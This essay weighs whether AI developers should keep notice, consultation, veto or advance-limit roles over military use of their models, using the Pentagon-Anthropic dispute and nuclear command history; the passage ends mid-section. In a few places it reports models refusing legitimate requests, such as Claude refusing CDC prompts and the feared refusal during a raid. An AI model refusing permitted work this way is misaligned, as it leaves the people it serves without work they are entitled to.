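# Should AI developers keep any consultation role over military use during fast-moving crises?

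## How the question arose, and the terms it needs

The United States military relies on some AI models that it did not build. In 2024, US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's language model, Claude, for work such as analysing intelligence and planning operations. Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy that lists things they may not do with the model. For slow work, the policy raises ordinary contract questions. It is harder to decide whether an officer with only minutes or seconds to act must ask the developer, meaning the company that trained the model, before using it in a way the policy restricts, and whether the developer can refuse.

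That question first reached the public on 24 February 2026, when the news site Semafor published *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). According to the article, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a hypothetical question in early December. If hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and Claude could help stop them, would Anthropic refuse because it forbids the use of its models in autonomous weapons? People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said to contact Anthropic and check, even during the attack. People who knew Anthropic's side said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. A spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said every contract draft Anthropic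 had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

The Washington Post published its version later the same week, and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried it as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*. In this version, a defence official said the meeting took place in January. The scenario involved one intercontinental ballistic missile instead of the hypersonic missiles, and the official paraphrased Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Those words have since circulated as if Amodei had spoken them. Anthropic denied this account in the same terms.

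### What the evidence supports about the exchange

Michael has since told the story more than once, and his accounts vary. On the All-In podcast in March, he described a scenario for Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence programme, in which a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said Anthropic replied, "OK, we'll give you an exception for that," and made another exception when he raised a drone swarm. He objected to negotiating exceptions one at a time because he could not predict every use the military might find for AI over the next 20 years. In Pirate Wires' *Inside Pentagon Anthropic deal culture clash*, he gives a similar list, starting with a swarm of hundreds of drones over a sleeping base at night.

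Later that month he posted on X that 15 witnesses had heard Amodei say he "would consider an exception" for a missile attack that would kill millions of Americans. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who sides firmly with Anthropic, quotes the post in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules* (2026). The post differs from the account on the podcast, because considering an exception is less than granting one.

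Michael's sworn version is different again. By then the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and Anthropic had sued. Michael's memorandum supporting the designation accused the company of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Asked to explain that phrase, he cited a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, he declared, Anthropic's leaders had "expressed that DoW would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of its red lines, which are lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes this declaration in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The passage does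 not mention a missile. Mowshowitz reproduces it with the date 7 December, but either date fits Semafor's early December date better than the Post's January one.

Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, also declared under oath that the company had never wanted a role in approving operations. She said it had offered a clause stating that the licence "does not grant or confer any right to control or veto lawful" operational decisions. Michael replied on X that Heck had not been in the room.

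A court filing on 30 June 2026 made public the emails between Amodei and Michael from 4 December to 4 March. Constantin (2026) reported in *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* that Michael would not accept a distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. This matters to the missile case because an exception for missile defence needs some such distinction. Lin had the emails when she ruled in August, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policies. But she ruled on written evidence, without a trial, and the two sides' conflicting accounts of what Amodei said aloud in December remain unresolved.

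The two sides agree on more than the first reports suggested. They discussed a missile attack, and Anthropic was willing to make some exception for it, as Michael himself acknowledged on a podcast. They disagree about when the exception would have taken effect. Anthropic says it would have been in the contract before any attack, while Michael has sworn that officers would have had to call and ask for it. Mowshowitz argues for a more mundane reading, in which Anthropic's leaders may have said only that any customer who wants to go beyond the terms of a contract has to ask the other party. This seems a plausible explanation for why the two sides remember the meeting so differently, but nothing public confirms it.

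Michael's better argument does not depend on the disputed sentence. As a Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." If that is right, a generous exception for missiles would not have solved the problem, because the next emergency may be one that nobody listed.

### Five things a developer's role could mean

Much of the public quarrel failed to distinguish between arrangements that would work quite differently in practice. Defending against a missile attack makes the differences clear because it is an extreme form of *time-critical use*, meaning a military use in which waiting for an answer from outside the chain of command could defeat its purpose. Suppose radar has picked up an incoming missile and Michael's 90 seconds are running. A commercial model sorts the warhead from the decoys and proposes which interceptors to fire, and an officer has to decide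 whether to accept the proposal.

Under a duty of *notice*, the developer gets a message when the officer fires or the next morning. The officer doesn't wait for a reply, so notice doesn't slow the interceptors. The developer can use what it learns to correct a fault, protest, or reconsider renewing the contract.

*Consultation* requires more than notice, because the officer must seek the developer's view before firing, though the officer remains free to act against it. An engineer on call might give a useful warning, such as that this version of the model mistakes burning debris for warheads. But the call takes time, and there has to be a rule for when no one answers. Letting the officer proceed after ten seconds of ringing would reduce consultation to something close to notice, while if the officer had to keep calling, an unanswered phone could block the launch.

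A *veto* is a contractual right or a technical power to stop the use. A developer with only the contractual right can object and later sue, but it cannot stop the military from launching the interceptors. Technical power would let it cut off the model or make it useless. Lin found that Anthropic's limits on the military were contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

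A *dual-key system* requires two separate parties to consent before anyone can use the weapon. If communications fail and the officer hears nothing from the developer, the officer cannot fire, whereas a developer with only a veto would have to object to prevent it.

Under the last arrangement, *advance limits*, the two sides write down which uses the contract permits and forbids months before any attack, and nobody approves anything during the operation. If the contract permits missile defence, the officer fires without calling anyone. If not, the officer must find another tool or break the contract.

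Advance limits are hard to apply to cases their drafters didn't foresee. If a contract banned autonomous weapons in general and its drafters never thought of a particular missile, everyone would want an exception once the attack had begun, and someone would have to grant it. A contract that required no approvals would then have created a need for one in the middle of an attack. Michael's sworn account describes this situation, whatever Amodei actually said. Mowshowitz replies that in a real emergency the military would act first, break the terms and seek permission afterwards, which he describes as standard practice in military contracts. If so, unforeseen cases would fall under notice rather than prior approval. It would be better to write that into the contract than to leave an officer to guess during an attack.

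### Always, never, and who decides

Armed forces have dealt with a version of this problem since early in the nuclear age, and much of the useful thinking about it comes from that experience. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), a chapter comparing nuclear with cyber command, Feaver and Geers explain that American political leaders wanted nuclear weapons to be *always* available, even after a surprise attack, and *never* to go off by accident or without a proper order. Steps that secure one of these aims often weaken the other, a conflict known as the always/never dilemma.

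A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear warhead unusable until a higher authority releases the code. It stops a thief or a rogue lieutenant from firing the missile. But if an enemy strike destroys the headquarters that holds the code, a crew in the field cannot fire either, even if it is under attack and has a standing order to fire in those circumstances. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), describes a force that would "fail impotent". The lock still prevents unauthorized use, as "never" requires, but it also prevents the authorized use that "always" requires.

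Removing it also creates a risk. A commander given authority in advance, as some were by President Eisenhower in the 1950s, must hold everything needed to issue a valid launch order, or the authority is useless once communications fail. Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander can also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain.

In Narang's view, all states hand over the ability to fire at some stage, but they differ in whether they do it in peacetime, early in a crisis or deep into a war. A developer's role could also depend on timing. A duty to consult might apply in peacetime and lapse once an attack is under way. People overlook this option when they argue only about whether developers should have a role.

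Feaver and Geers turn the dilemma into a trilemma by adding civilian control. Leaders wanted political authorities to control nuclear weapons much more tightly than conventional ones, and some of the measures that ensured this worsened the conflict between "always" and "never". If only the president may release a weapon, an enemy can disarm the country by killing or isolating the president.

Of the three demands, a developer could most plausibly help with "never", because it has watched its model fail in testing. In a January 2026 email, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposed limits came from knowing how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". A warning from someone with that knowledge might keep an officer from shooting down an airliner that the model had labelled a missile. But it is doubtful how much of this help could arrive within 90 seconds. Anthropic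 cannot see what military users ask Claude, so its engineer would pick up the phone knowing less about the situation than the officer who called.

Any arrangement that makes the officer wait would make it harder to meet the "always" requirement, that a weapon work whenever it is properly ordered to. If the officer needs the developer's consent, the weapon also depends on the developer. An enemy could then attack the developer's telephone lines or night staff, and its bankruptcy or a quarrel among its directors would become a military problem. But a weapon that fires at the wrong object also fails the "always" requirement. A developer that reports a fault months ahead makes the system more dependable without delaying the officer in a crisis.

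Civilian control is the demand people most easily misread here, because Amodei and everyone on Anthropic's board are civilians. Feaver and Geers use the term to mean control by political authorities who answer to voters. In that sense a company's veto reduces civilian control, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drew on this idea when he declared that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. The objection weakens if elected officials create the check themselves. A legislature that required notice to a developer, or consent from a public body, would be exercising civilian control, though it would have to answer for any delay that followed.

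The nuclear comparison has limits. Feaver and Geers themselves warn that the always/never dilemma applies somewhat differently to cyber conflict than to nuclear weapons, because the United States prepared for nuclear war without fighting one but is under some form of cyber attack almost all the time. AI models look more like the cyber case because soldiers and analysts use them daily, for routine tasks as well as grave ones. A rule written for the gravest moments may suit few of their other uses.

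The missile is also a lopsided test because hardly anyone wants it to land. Michael called an autonomous shot at a missile in space low-risk, and Anthropic says it would have allowed one. The example clearly shows the harm a delay can do but very little of the harm a check might prevent, because the shot itself carries so little risk. If the target were instead a list of people whom a model had picked out of surveillance data, and the decision were just as urgent, the balance between "always" and "never" would look quite different.

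### Three positions and where they part

One position is that a developer should have no part in operations once it has supplied the model. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Hegseth told Amodei he would not let any company dictate the terms of operational decisions or object to individual uses. The Pentagon also asked its suppliers to accept "all lawful uses". A second position is that the developer should fix limits in the contract beforehand and then stay out of operations. Anthropic's position is close to this, since Amodei accepts in the company's *Statement Department of War* that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. A third position is that the developer or a public body should keep some check running while the armed force uses the model. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon goes a little way in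 that direction. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown*, the company wanted no say over specific lawful military actions but kept the right to build technical guardrails.

The disagreement is about five points. The first and most obvious is whether a crisis leaves enough time for anyone outside the chain of command to be useful. The second is the historical record, because governments have shared control over weapons before, and their experience is better evidence than a hypothetical. The third is technical power, because a developer that can neither see nor stop a model on a classified network cannot enforce a veto. The fourth is the developer's special knowledge, which is the best reason to consult it, though the strength of that reason depends on whether a commander could have learned the same things from tests months earlier. The fifth is what limits a supplier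 may legally insist on, and what a government may legally do to a supplier that will not drop them.

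## The case for no developer role

In a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth gave his officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

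Such language removes the developer's own list of forbidden uses and leaves only the legal limits. Defense One (2026) explained at the time that a use of AI then has to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general. An officer who wants a model to rank targets would ask a military lawyer whether the strike is legal, and the supplier's opinion of that use would not affect the decision.

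Hegseth also wanted soldiers to have new models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. Many people would dispute that judgement, but the main arguments for keeping developers out of operations don't depend on it, and they would also apply to a slower, more cautious force.

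### Who answers for the use of force

Michael made the democratic argument to reporters in February. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he said that Congress writes the bills, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations. He said he would not let a company add "a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed".

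The argument is that AI developers can't be held accountable for a mistake in the way that officials can. If a strike kills the wrong people, a court martial can try the officer who ordered it, Congress can summon the defence secretary, and voters can turn out the president's party. None of them can do much to a developer's chief executive whose refusal over the phone lets a missile through.

Some of the Pentagon's critics also object to companies making these decisions. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, worries that private corporations now make choices in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", including choices about a model's guardrails. But she wants independent experts to assess the risks, which is very different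 from allowing all lawful uses. Her position shows that the company can be denied a say without excluding everyone else outside the department.

Michael also assumes that lawmakers have acted. In late April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Congress had not. On autonomous weapons, Michael pointed to regulations that the department itself has issued over the years. Yet Hegseth's memorandum sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not found in statute. If that power extends to the rules on autonomy, the department can loosen its own limits, and a "lawful" use standard restricts it less than it seems to. Leaving the limits to the law therefore means leaving many of them to the Pentagon, though this doesn't entitle a company to set them instead.

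### Exceptions, and a supplier's goodwill

Michael's second argument was against bargaining over exceptions. He told Pirate Wires that when he took over the department's AI work in August 2025, he found 25 pages of conditions in the existing contract, including a ban on using Claude to plan strikes with missiles or bombs. Any exceptions he won would have to work across what he called a "three-million-person department".

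The size of the department matters as much as the number of exceptions. If the contract lists 40 permitted emergencies, a duty officer at three in the morning has to know that the list exists and recognise that what is on the radar qualifies. If it doesn't, the request for an exception may have to go through a contractor between the military and the developer. Officers already train in the law of war and have military lawyers to ask. Michael would rather they apply that one standard than a different list for each model.

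His third argument concerns the military's dependence on a single supplier. After US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military was using Claude, whether the model had played a part. In Ma (2026), *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, Michael remembers wondering "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during the next such raid. He took this concern to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised they had no alternative supplier on their classified networks.

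The episode is weak evidence of a threat. Anthropic called the inquiry routine. Lin, ruling for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, noted that Michael had identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection to it. But Michael's worry doesn't depend on the supplier being hostile, because a military planner has to consider what a company could do in five years, under other managers and in a war its staff dislike.

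A model can refuse a request without any person deciding that it should. Lin's order describes how, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. An air-defence crew can't wait for a fix like that, as a health agency usually can.

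Michael's remedy is several suppliers, all on "the same exact terms". Matching terms matter because, if the main model fails, a backup with different forbidden uses may be useless for the task at hand. In May, DW reported that seven firms, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, had signed agreements for "lawful operational use" of their systems on classified networks.

Signing new suppliers did not quickly end the military's dependence on the old one. In October, Toh and Mullins wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They trace this dependence to a decades-long shift towards private suppliers of military technology. An "all lawful uses" clause does not reduce it, because a developer with no say over operations can still go bankrupt, fall behind its rivals or decline to sign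 the next contract.

### What Google agreed to

Google's April 2026 agreement is the fullest publicly known example of what the Pentagon wants. It lets the Pentagon use Google's AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The text isn't public, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from other outlets' accounts of reporting by The Information, a technology news site.

Three provisions of Google's agreement with the Pentagon bear on a developer's role. Google does not have "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* reports that the agreement names two things the system "should not be used for". One is mass surveillance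 inside the United States, and the other is autonomous weapons, including the choice of their targets, unless people keep "appropriate" oversight and control. Google must also adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Suppose the military wants Gemini, Google's model, to pick out vehicles from camera footage for armed drones to strike. An officer has chosen the area and the hour, but nobody will check each vehicle. Google's staff think this oversight falls short of "appropriate", but the Pentagon's lawyers think it is appropriate and lawful. Google cannot block the operation, because it has given up any right to veto a lawful decision. If a filter in the software then refuses the request, the government can ask Google to change the filter, and Google has to do it.

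That leaves Google free to protest and to walk away when the contract ends. It might also sue for breach, though a court could well read "should not be used for", which is weaker than "may not be used for", as a statement of hope. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took much the same view when the deal came out, and Axios quotes his complaint that Google "can't veto usage" and relies on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports that more than 600 Google employees signed a letter to the company's chief executive and that critics called the guardrails largely symbolic.

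They may be slightly too harsh. Google gave up its say only over lawful decisions, so it keeps whatever rights it would otherwise have against unlawful ones. Officers in the department who dislike a plan can also point to the wording. But to use those rights, Google would have to learn what was happening on a classified network and persuade someone with power over the operation that it was unlawful.

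Google's no-veto clause is less distinctive than the coverage suggested. Anthropic's head of policy swore that her company had offered the Pentagon almost the same words. If so, both companies were willing to give up a live veto and differed only on other terms. Anthropic wanted firm bans on two uses, while Google accepted soft wording on similar uses and let the government decide how to set Google's filters.

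### Other contracts, and the rules for the rest of government

In September, a lawsuit by The Intercept forced the release of more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. They cover the deals that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, worth up to $200 million each, and later amendments. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) mentions no clause in these documents like Google's waiver of a veto. The government had not yet handed over Google's classified agreement.

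The closest match to Google's duty to adjust its filters is a passage about models with "minimal refusal rates" in an OpenAI document. A Justice Department lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement within hours. The Pentagon and OpenAI both say it was a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the phrase. So the document is decent evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, but poor evidence that OpenAI agreed to it. OpenAI's February amendment also has a completely blacked-out section headed "System Oversight", with no counterpart in the papers released for Google and xAI.

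All four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about the dangers of future models, which complicates the idea of no developer role. The Pentagon evidently wants to hear from developers in meetings months ahead, but it objects to hearing from them during an operation or having to do what they say.

Civilian agencies nearly adopted the Pentagon's terms. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, published a draft contract clause. The law firm Baker Botts warned its clients that the draft overrode vendors' safety policies and gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that GSA had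 retreated from that licence by June.

GSA issued the final version at the start of October as a "deviation", which let it use the clause immediately and go through formal rulemaking later (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that it still takes precedence over any conflicting vendor terms. That matters less if the broad licence stayed out of the final version, because a vendor's ban on autonomous weapons conflicts with a right to every lawful use but not with rules about safeguarding government data, which are the clause's main subject.

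Hegseth set a deadline of 8 July for standard military language, but no such clause appears to be public. The Pentagon's latest contracting guidance, dated 20 October, instead provides templates for making sure that language models are truthful and politically neutral (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Harper mentions nothing about permitted uses. For now, "all lawful uses" seems to be set out in individual deals and in Hegseth's memorandum.

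### The comparison with arms makers

Much of the Pentagon's case rests on comparing AI with other military purchases, a comparison most people find persuasive at first. As Semafor summarised the military's view in January, the armed forces should decide how AI is used, as they do for any other weapon or technology they buy. The company that builds an interceptor designs and tests it and trains the crews, but it doesn't approve each shot, and hardly anyone thinks it should.

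The comparison with arms makers fits fairly well for a model already installed on a military network. Lin found that such a model is static once installed. The developer's involvement ends at delivery. AI companies can also choose what to build, as arms makers can. In February, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported, but it signed the classified agreement two months later.

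The comparison is weaker here because Claude has a much wider range of uses than an interceptor, which can hit things in the air and do little else. The missile's buyer and maker agree a specification, test against it, and know by the day of sale what the missile can do. Claude has no such specification. It can summarise a report, write computer code or pick names out of surveillance data, and a soldier can switch between these tasks by typing a different sentence. Anthropic's usage policy partly serves as a specification by ruling out "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

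Arms makers set limits of that kind too. An aircraft manual gives a maximum speed, and a pilot who exceeds it may lose a wing. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare is something like that limit, since Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet do the job reliably. But a pilot who exceeds the maximum speed to escape a missile does not have to consult the manufacturer first. And the ban on mass surveillance is only partly about reliability. Anthropic also thinks that existing law fails to deal with what AI makes possible, and aircraft manuals don't contain opinions of that kind. Michael was objecting to such opinions when he complained, in remarks Semafor quoted, that a model with a "policy bias" should not help Lockheed Martin design his weapons.

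Frequent updates are a further problem. A crew may fire the same type of missile for decades and learn its faults, but developers replace their models within months. A new Claude is a newly trained model, so old test results are only a rough guide to it. At a May appeal hearing on the Anthropic dispute, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI three months from now "will be totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Hegseth's 30-day target makes the problem worse.

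The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work before they approve it. People under pressure will still ask for things that no tester tried, especially in a crisis. Engineers can often calculate how a missile will behave beyond its rated range, but a language model may give a fluent wrong answer with no sign that the request falls outside what was tested.

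The Pentagon would probably reply that armies have always used general-purpose goods. They drive commercial trucks and plan campaigns on office software without consulting the manufacturers. It could add that the department runs its own evaluations, which Anthropic neither performs nor supervises. If a model is unpredictable, that is a reason for commanders to trust it less or for the department not to buy it, but a poor reason to consult a company that can't fully predict it either. Michael told Breaking Defense, "We want guardrails", so long as they suit military work.

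This is a good argument against consulting the developer during an attack, but it is weaker on testing. Hegseth's memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers" to rapid fielding. If the department plans to rely on its own tests instead of the developer's limits, it should give its testers more time than a 30-day cycle allows.

### A live veto and a limit agreed beforehand

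The Pentagon has a strong case against giving the developer a veto during an operation. Even if the developer had excellent judgement, calling them would take time, and the person who answered would not be the one to face an inquiry.

The case against limits in a contract is much weaker, though Hegseth and Michael often argue as if the two were the same. When the department signs a contract that bans a use, an official accountable to the president has accepted the ban. That official could have refused and bought from someone else, which Lin said the department is free to do. Michael's charge that a company was dictating policy had some force in early 2026, when the Pentagon had no alternative supplier. "We need them and we need them now," a defence official told Axios before Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. The charge has less force now that seven other firms have signed.

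A better version of the complaint is that Michael's contract kept the same terms after voters changed the government. He inherited it from Biden administration officials, whom he described as "asleep at the wheel". Shorter contracts, or a right to reopen them, would solve most of this problem.

The argument about exceptions also changes when the limits are in writing. The law of war is a set of written limits too, and it does not cover every case. When it doesn't, a commander, with a lawyer's advice, can interpret it on the spot and answer for the interpretation later. A contract could likewise let the department interpret its limits during an operation and settle any dispute with the developer afterwards. Michael could still fairly object to teaching three million people a second set of rules, especially if every supplier wrote different ones.

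Dependence on a developer is also less of a problem when the military knows the limit in advance. A force that learns in January that it may not use Claude to fire weapons can look for another system before it needs one, but it can't plan around a supplier that decides during the crisis. This planning works only if the limit is clear enough and another supplier will sell what the first one won't. In early 2026, the Pentagon had one model on its classified networks, so it could not count on another supplier to provide what the first one wouldn't.

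## The case for limits fixed in advance

Anthropic claims the right to set terms before it supplies a model, and accepts that the armed forces decide how to use it within those terms. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to "limit use of our technology in an ad hoc manner". If a ban applies to every operation, the company does not need to judge individual ones.

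When he published this on 26 February, a day before the Pentagon's deadline, few limits were still in dispute. According to Lin's August order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions after the Pentagon asked in the autumn of 2025 for permission for all lawful uses. Its policy for military customers already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

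### Anthropic's two limits

Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but objects to mass surveillance at home. As an example, he wrote that current law lets the government buy commercially available records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. No office has enough analysts to read millions of such records, but a model could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Lin also quotes emails to the Pentagon in which Anthropic raised a practical worry that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

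Michael replied on X that the department doesn't do mass surveillance because it is already illegal. If so, the ban would take nothing away from the military. But he and Amodei seem to mean different things by "mass surveillance." According to Constantin's account of the released emails in The Next Web, *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), Amodei pointed out that American law permits some domestic surveillance. A contract for all lawful uses would allow whatever surveillance the law permits, including searches of purchased records.

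The ban on autonomous weapons has a different basis. Amodei considers today's AI models too unreliable to run weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he spoke of a "basic unpredictability" in AI models that nobody has solved. He also doubts that such weapons, without proper oversight, would show the judgement of trained troops. His opposition isn't permanent, however. He calls the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and thinks fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. Anthropic offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but he says the department did not accept.

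American forces have used autonomous weapons for more than 40 years, according to Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official quoted by Yudilevich, a blogger for The Times of Israel. Those systems rely on older technology, and the Pentagon tested them thoroughly. A gun that fires at anything flying fast towards a ship does one narrow job, and engineers can test it on that job. Horowitz's point doesn't refute Amodei's, which concerns language models, but it means that a ban on the new systems has to exclude weapons that already work.

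The ban on autonomous weapons rests mainly on reliability, so it should end when the models are good enough. If Anthropic alone decides when that is, the Pentagon has to guess the company's future opinion to plan a new generation of weapons. Michael said he needed "a reliable, steady partner" on autonomy, in remarks carried by The Republic, and this is a fair complaint against an open-ended ban. A contract could address it by setting the test in advance. For example, the ban might end once a model, over a set number of trials, mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones less often than trained crews do. The surveillance ban has no similar end point, because a more capable model increases the danger that worries Amodei.

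### The missile exception and Heck's declaration

Anthropic says every draft included an exception for missile defence, and its spokesman told Albergotti that the exception also covered "similar uses". Amodei repeated to Hegseth on 24 February that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence.

An exception for missile defense may seem odd from a company that thinks its models too unreliable to choose targets. It is easiest to defend by comparing the likely mistakes. Firing at a decoy wastes an interceptor, while failing to fire at a real missile may let a city be destroyed. Missiles also carry no people. But the comparison fails if the model mistakes an airliner for a missile, so even this exception depends on good testing.

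Heck's sworn denial that Anthropic wanted to approve operations covers what every employee said in the negotiations, according to the news site AIChief. She added that nobody at the Pentagon had raised the fear of Anthropic disabling its model mid-operation until the government's lawyers put it in their court papers. (Another executive swore that the company had no "kill switch".)

Anthropic disclaimed any veto in a clause of a contract it proposed on 4 March, according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*. The date weakens the clause as evidence, because Hegseth had announced the supply chain risk designation five days earlier and Anthropic had strong reason to be reassuring. The clause shows what the company would sign in March, not what Amodei said in December. But if the Pentagon had accepted it, it would have bound Anthropic regardless of any earlier statements.

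The two sides may have been close to agreement by then. On the same day, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic and the DoW* (2026) that shortly before the deadline Michael had described the remaining differences as "only a few words here and there". Mowshowitz replies that a few words often matter quite a lot, which is true of a limit of this kind.

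### Why a written limit takes no time to apply

A written limit would settle what a system may do before a crisis begins, so the commander would not have to call anyone. The commander would rarely even read the contract. Months earlier, the department's lawyers would have turned it into instructions, for example that crews may let the system assign interceptors to missiles but a person must approve any strike on a vehicle. Engineers would have set up the software to match, and crews would have practised with it.

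Mowshowitz goes further and argues that a live call could never help. He says a large language model is too slow and imprecise to run an interceptor, so it makes more sense to have Claude help write a specialised program beforehand. If Claude did refuse a request during an attack, neither Amodei nor anyone else could fix it in time, so he thinks the military should look for such refusals in war games. He concedes that fighting a drone swarm might include some tasks better suited to Claude.

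This supports settling matters early, though it deals with the easiest case. Mowshowitz himself expects the military to use Claude to work out whom to target, which can take hours. When it does, there is time to call the developer, so lack of time can't be the only reason to keep it out. Anthropic's position also rests on the principle that military decisions belong to the department.

Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the two limits had not held up the military's use of its models. That qualification matters because Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude, and it could not detect a planner dropping an idea after reading the ban. It is more telling that the department gave Claude high-level security approvals while working under these limits, and that Lin found no sign it then regarded the limits as a security risk.

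### Who interprets an unclear limit

The main objection comes from Jeremy Lewin, an under secretary of state, who wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that no company should dictate terms of use, because terms "can change and are subject to interpretation". Even when the wording is settled in advance, people can disagree about what it means, and whoever decides that during a crisis can stop the operation.

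Suppose military intelligence learns that a foreign sabotage team has landed in the United States and will attack a naval base within six hours. Analysts want Claude to search purchased phone-location records for everyone who passed through three airports that morning. Anthropic allows searches for foreign agents, but most of the phones belong to Americans. If the department's lawyers interpret the ban on mass surveillance, they can clear the search and the analysts can start. If Anthropic has to agree with their interpretation, a company lawyer decides whether the search happens, even though the contract never mentions approval.

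Experts disagree about what such limits cover. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University says that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks that, by a simple definition, any mass data collection becomes mass surveillance once someone asks an AI to look at it. His definition would rule out the airport search, while a narrower one, limited to months of monitoring people who aren't suspected of anything, would permit it.

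A senior official complained to Axios about a "considerable gray area" around Anthropic's restrictions. Asaro suggests that surveillance may be impossible to define in the age of AI, or that officials may want the forbidden uses and prefer not to say so. Even if he is right to suspect the officials, the complaint still needs an answer, because an honest official would also find the airport search hard to judge.

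The ban on autonomous weapons has a clearer definition, but it can still allow systems that involve very little human judgment. Asaro points to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly use AI to produce huge lists of targets for a person to approve before each strike. That approval puts them outside a ban on weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely, even though it might last five seconds, with the model doing nearly all the choosing. A commander who consulted the rule would quickly get a definite yes without anyone asking how carefully the list had been checked, which is what worries Asaro.

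### The inquiry to Palantir

The closest thing to a real test came when an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about Claude's part in the January raid that captured Maduro. The two sides have since argued about what the question meant.

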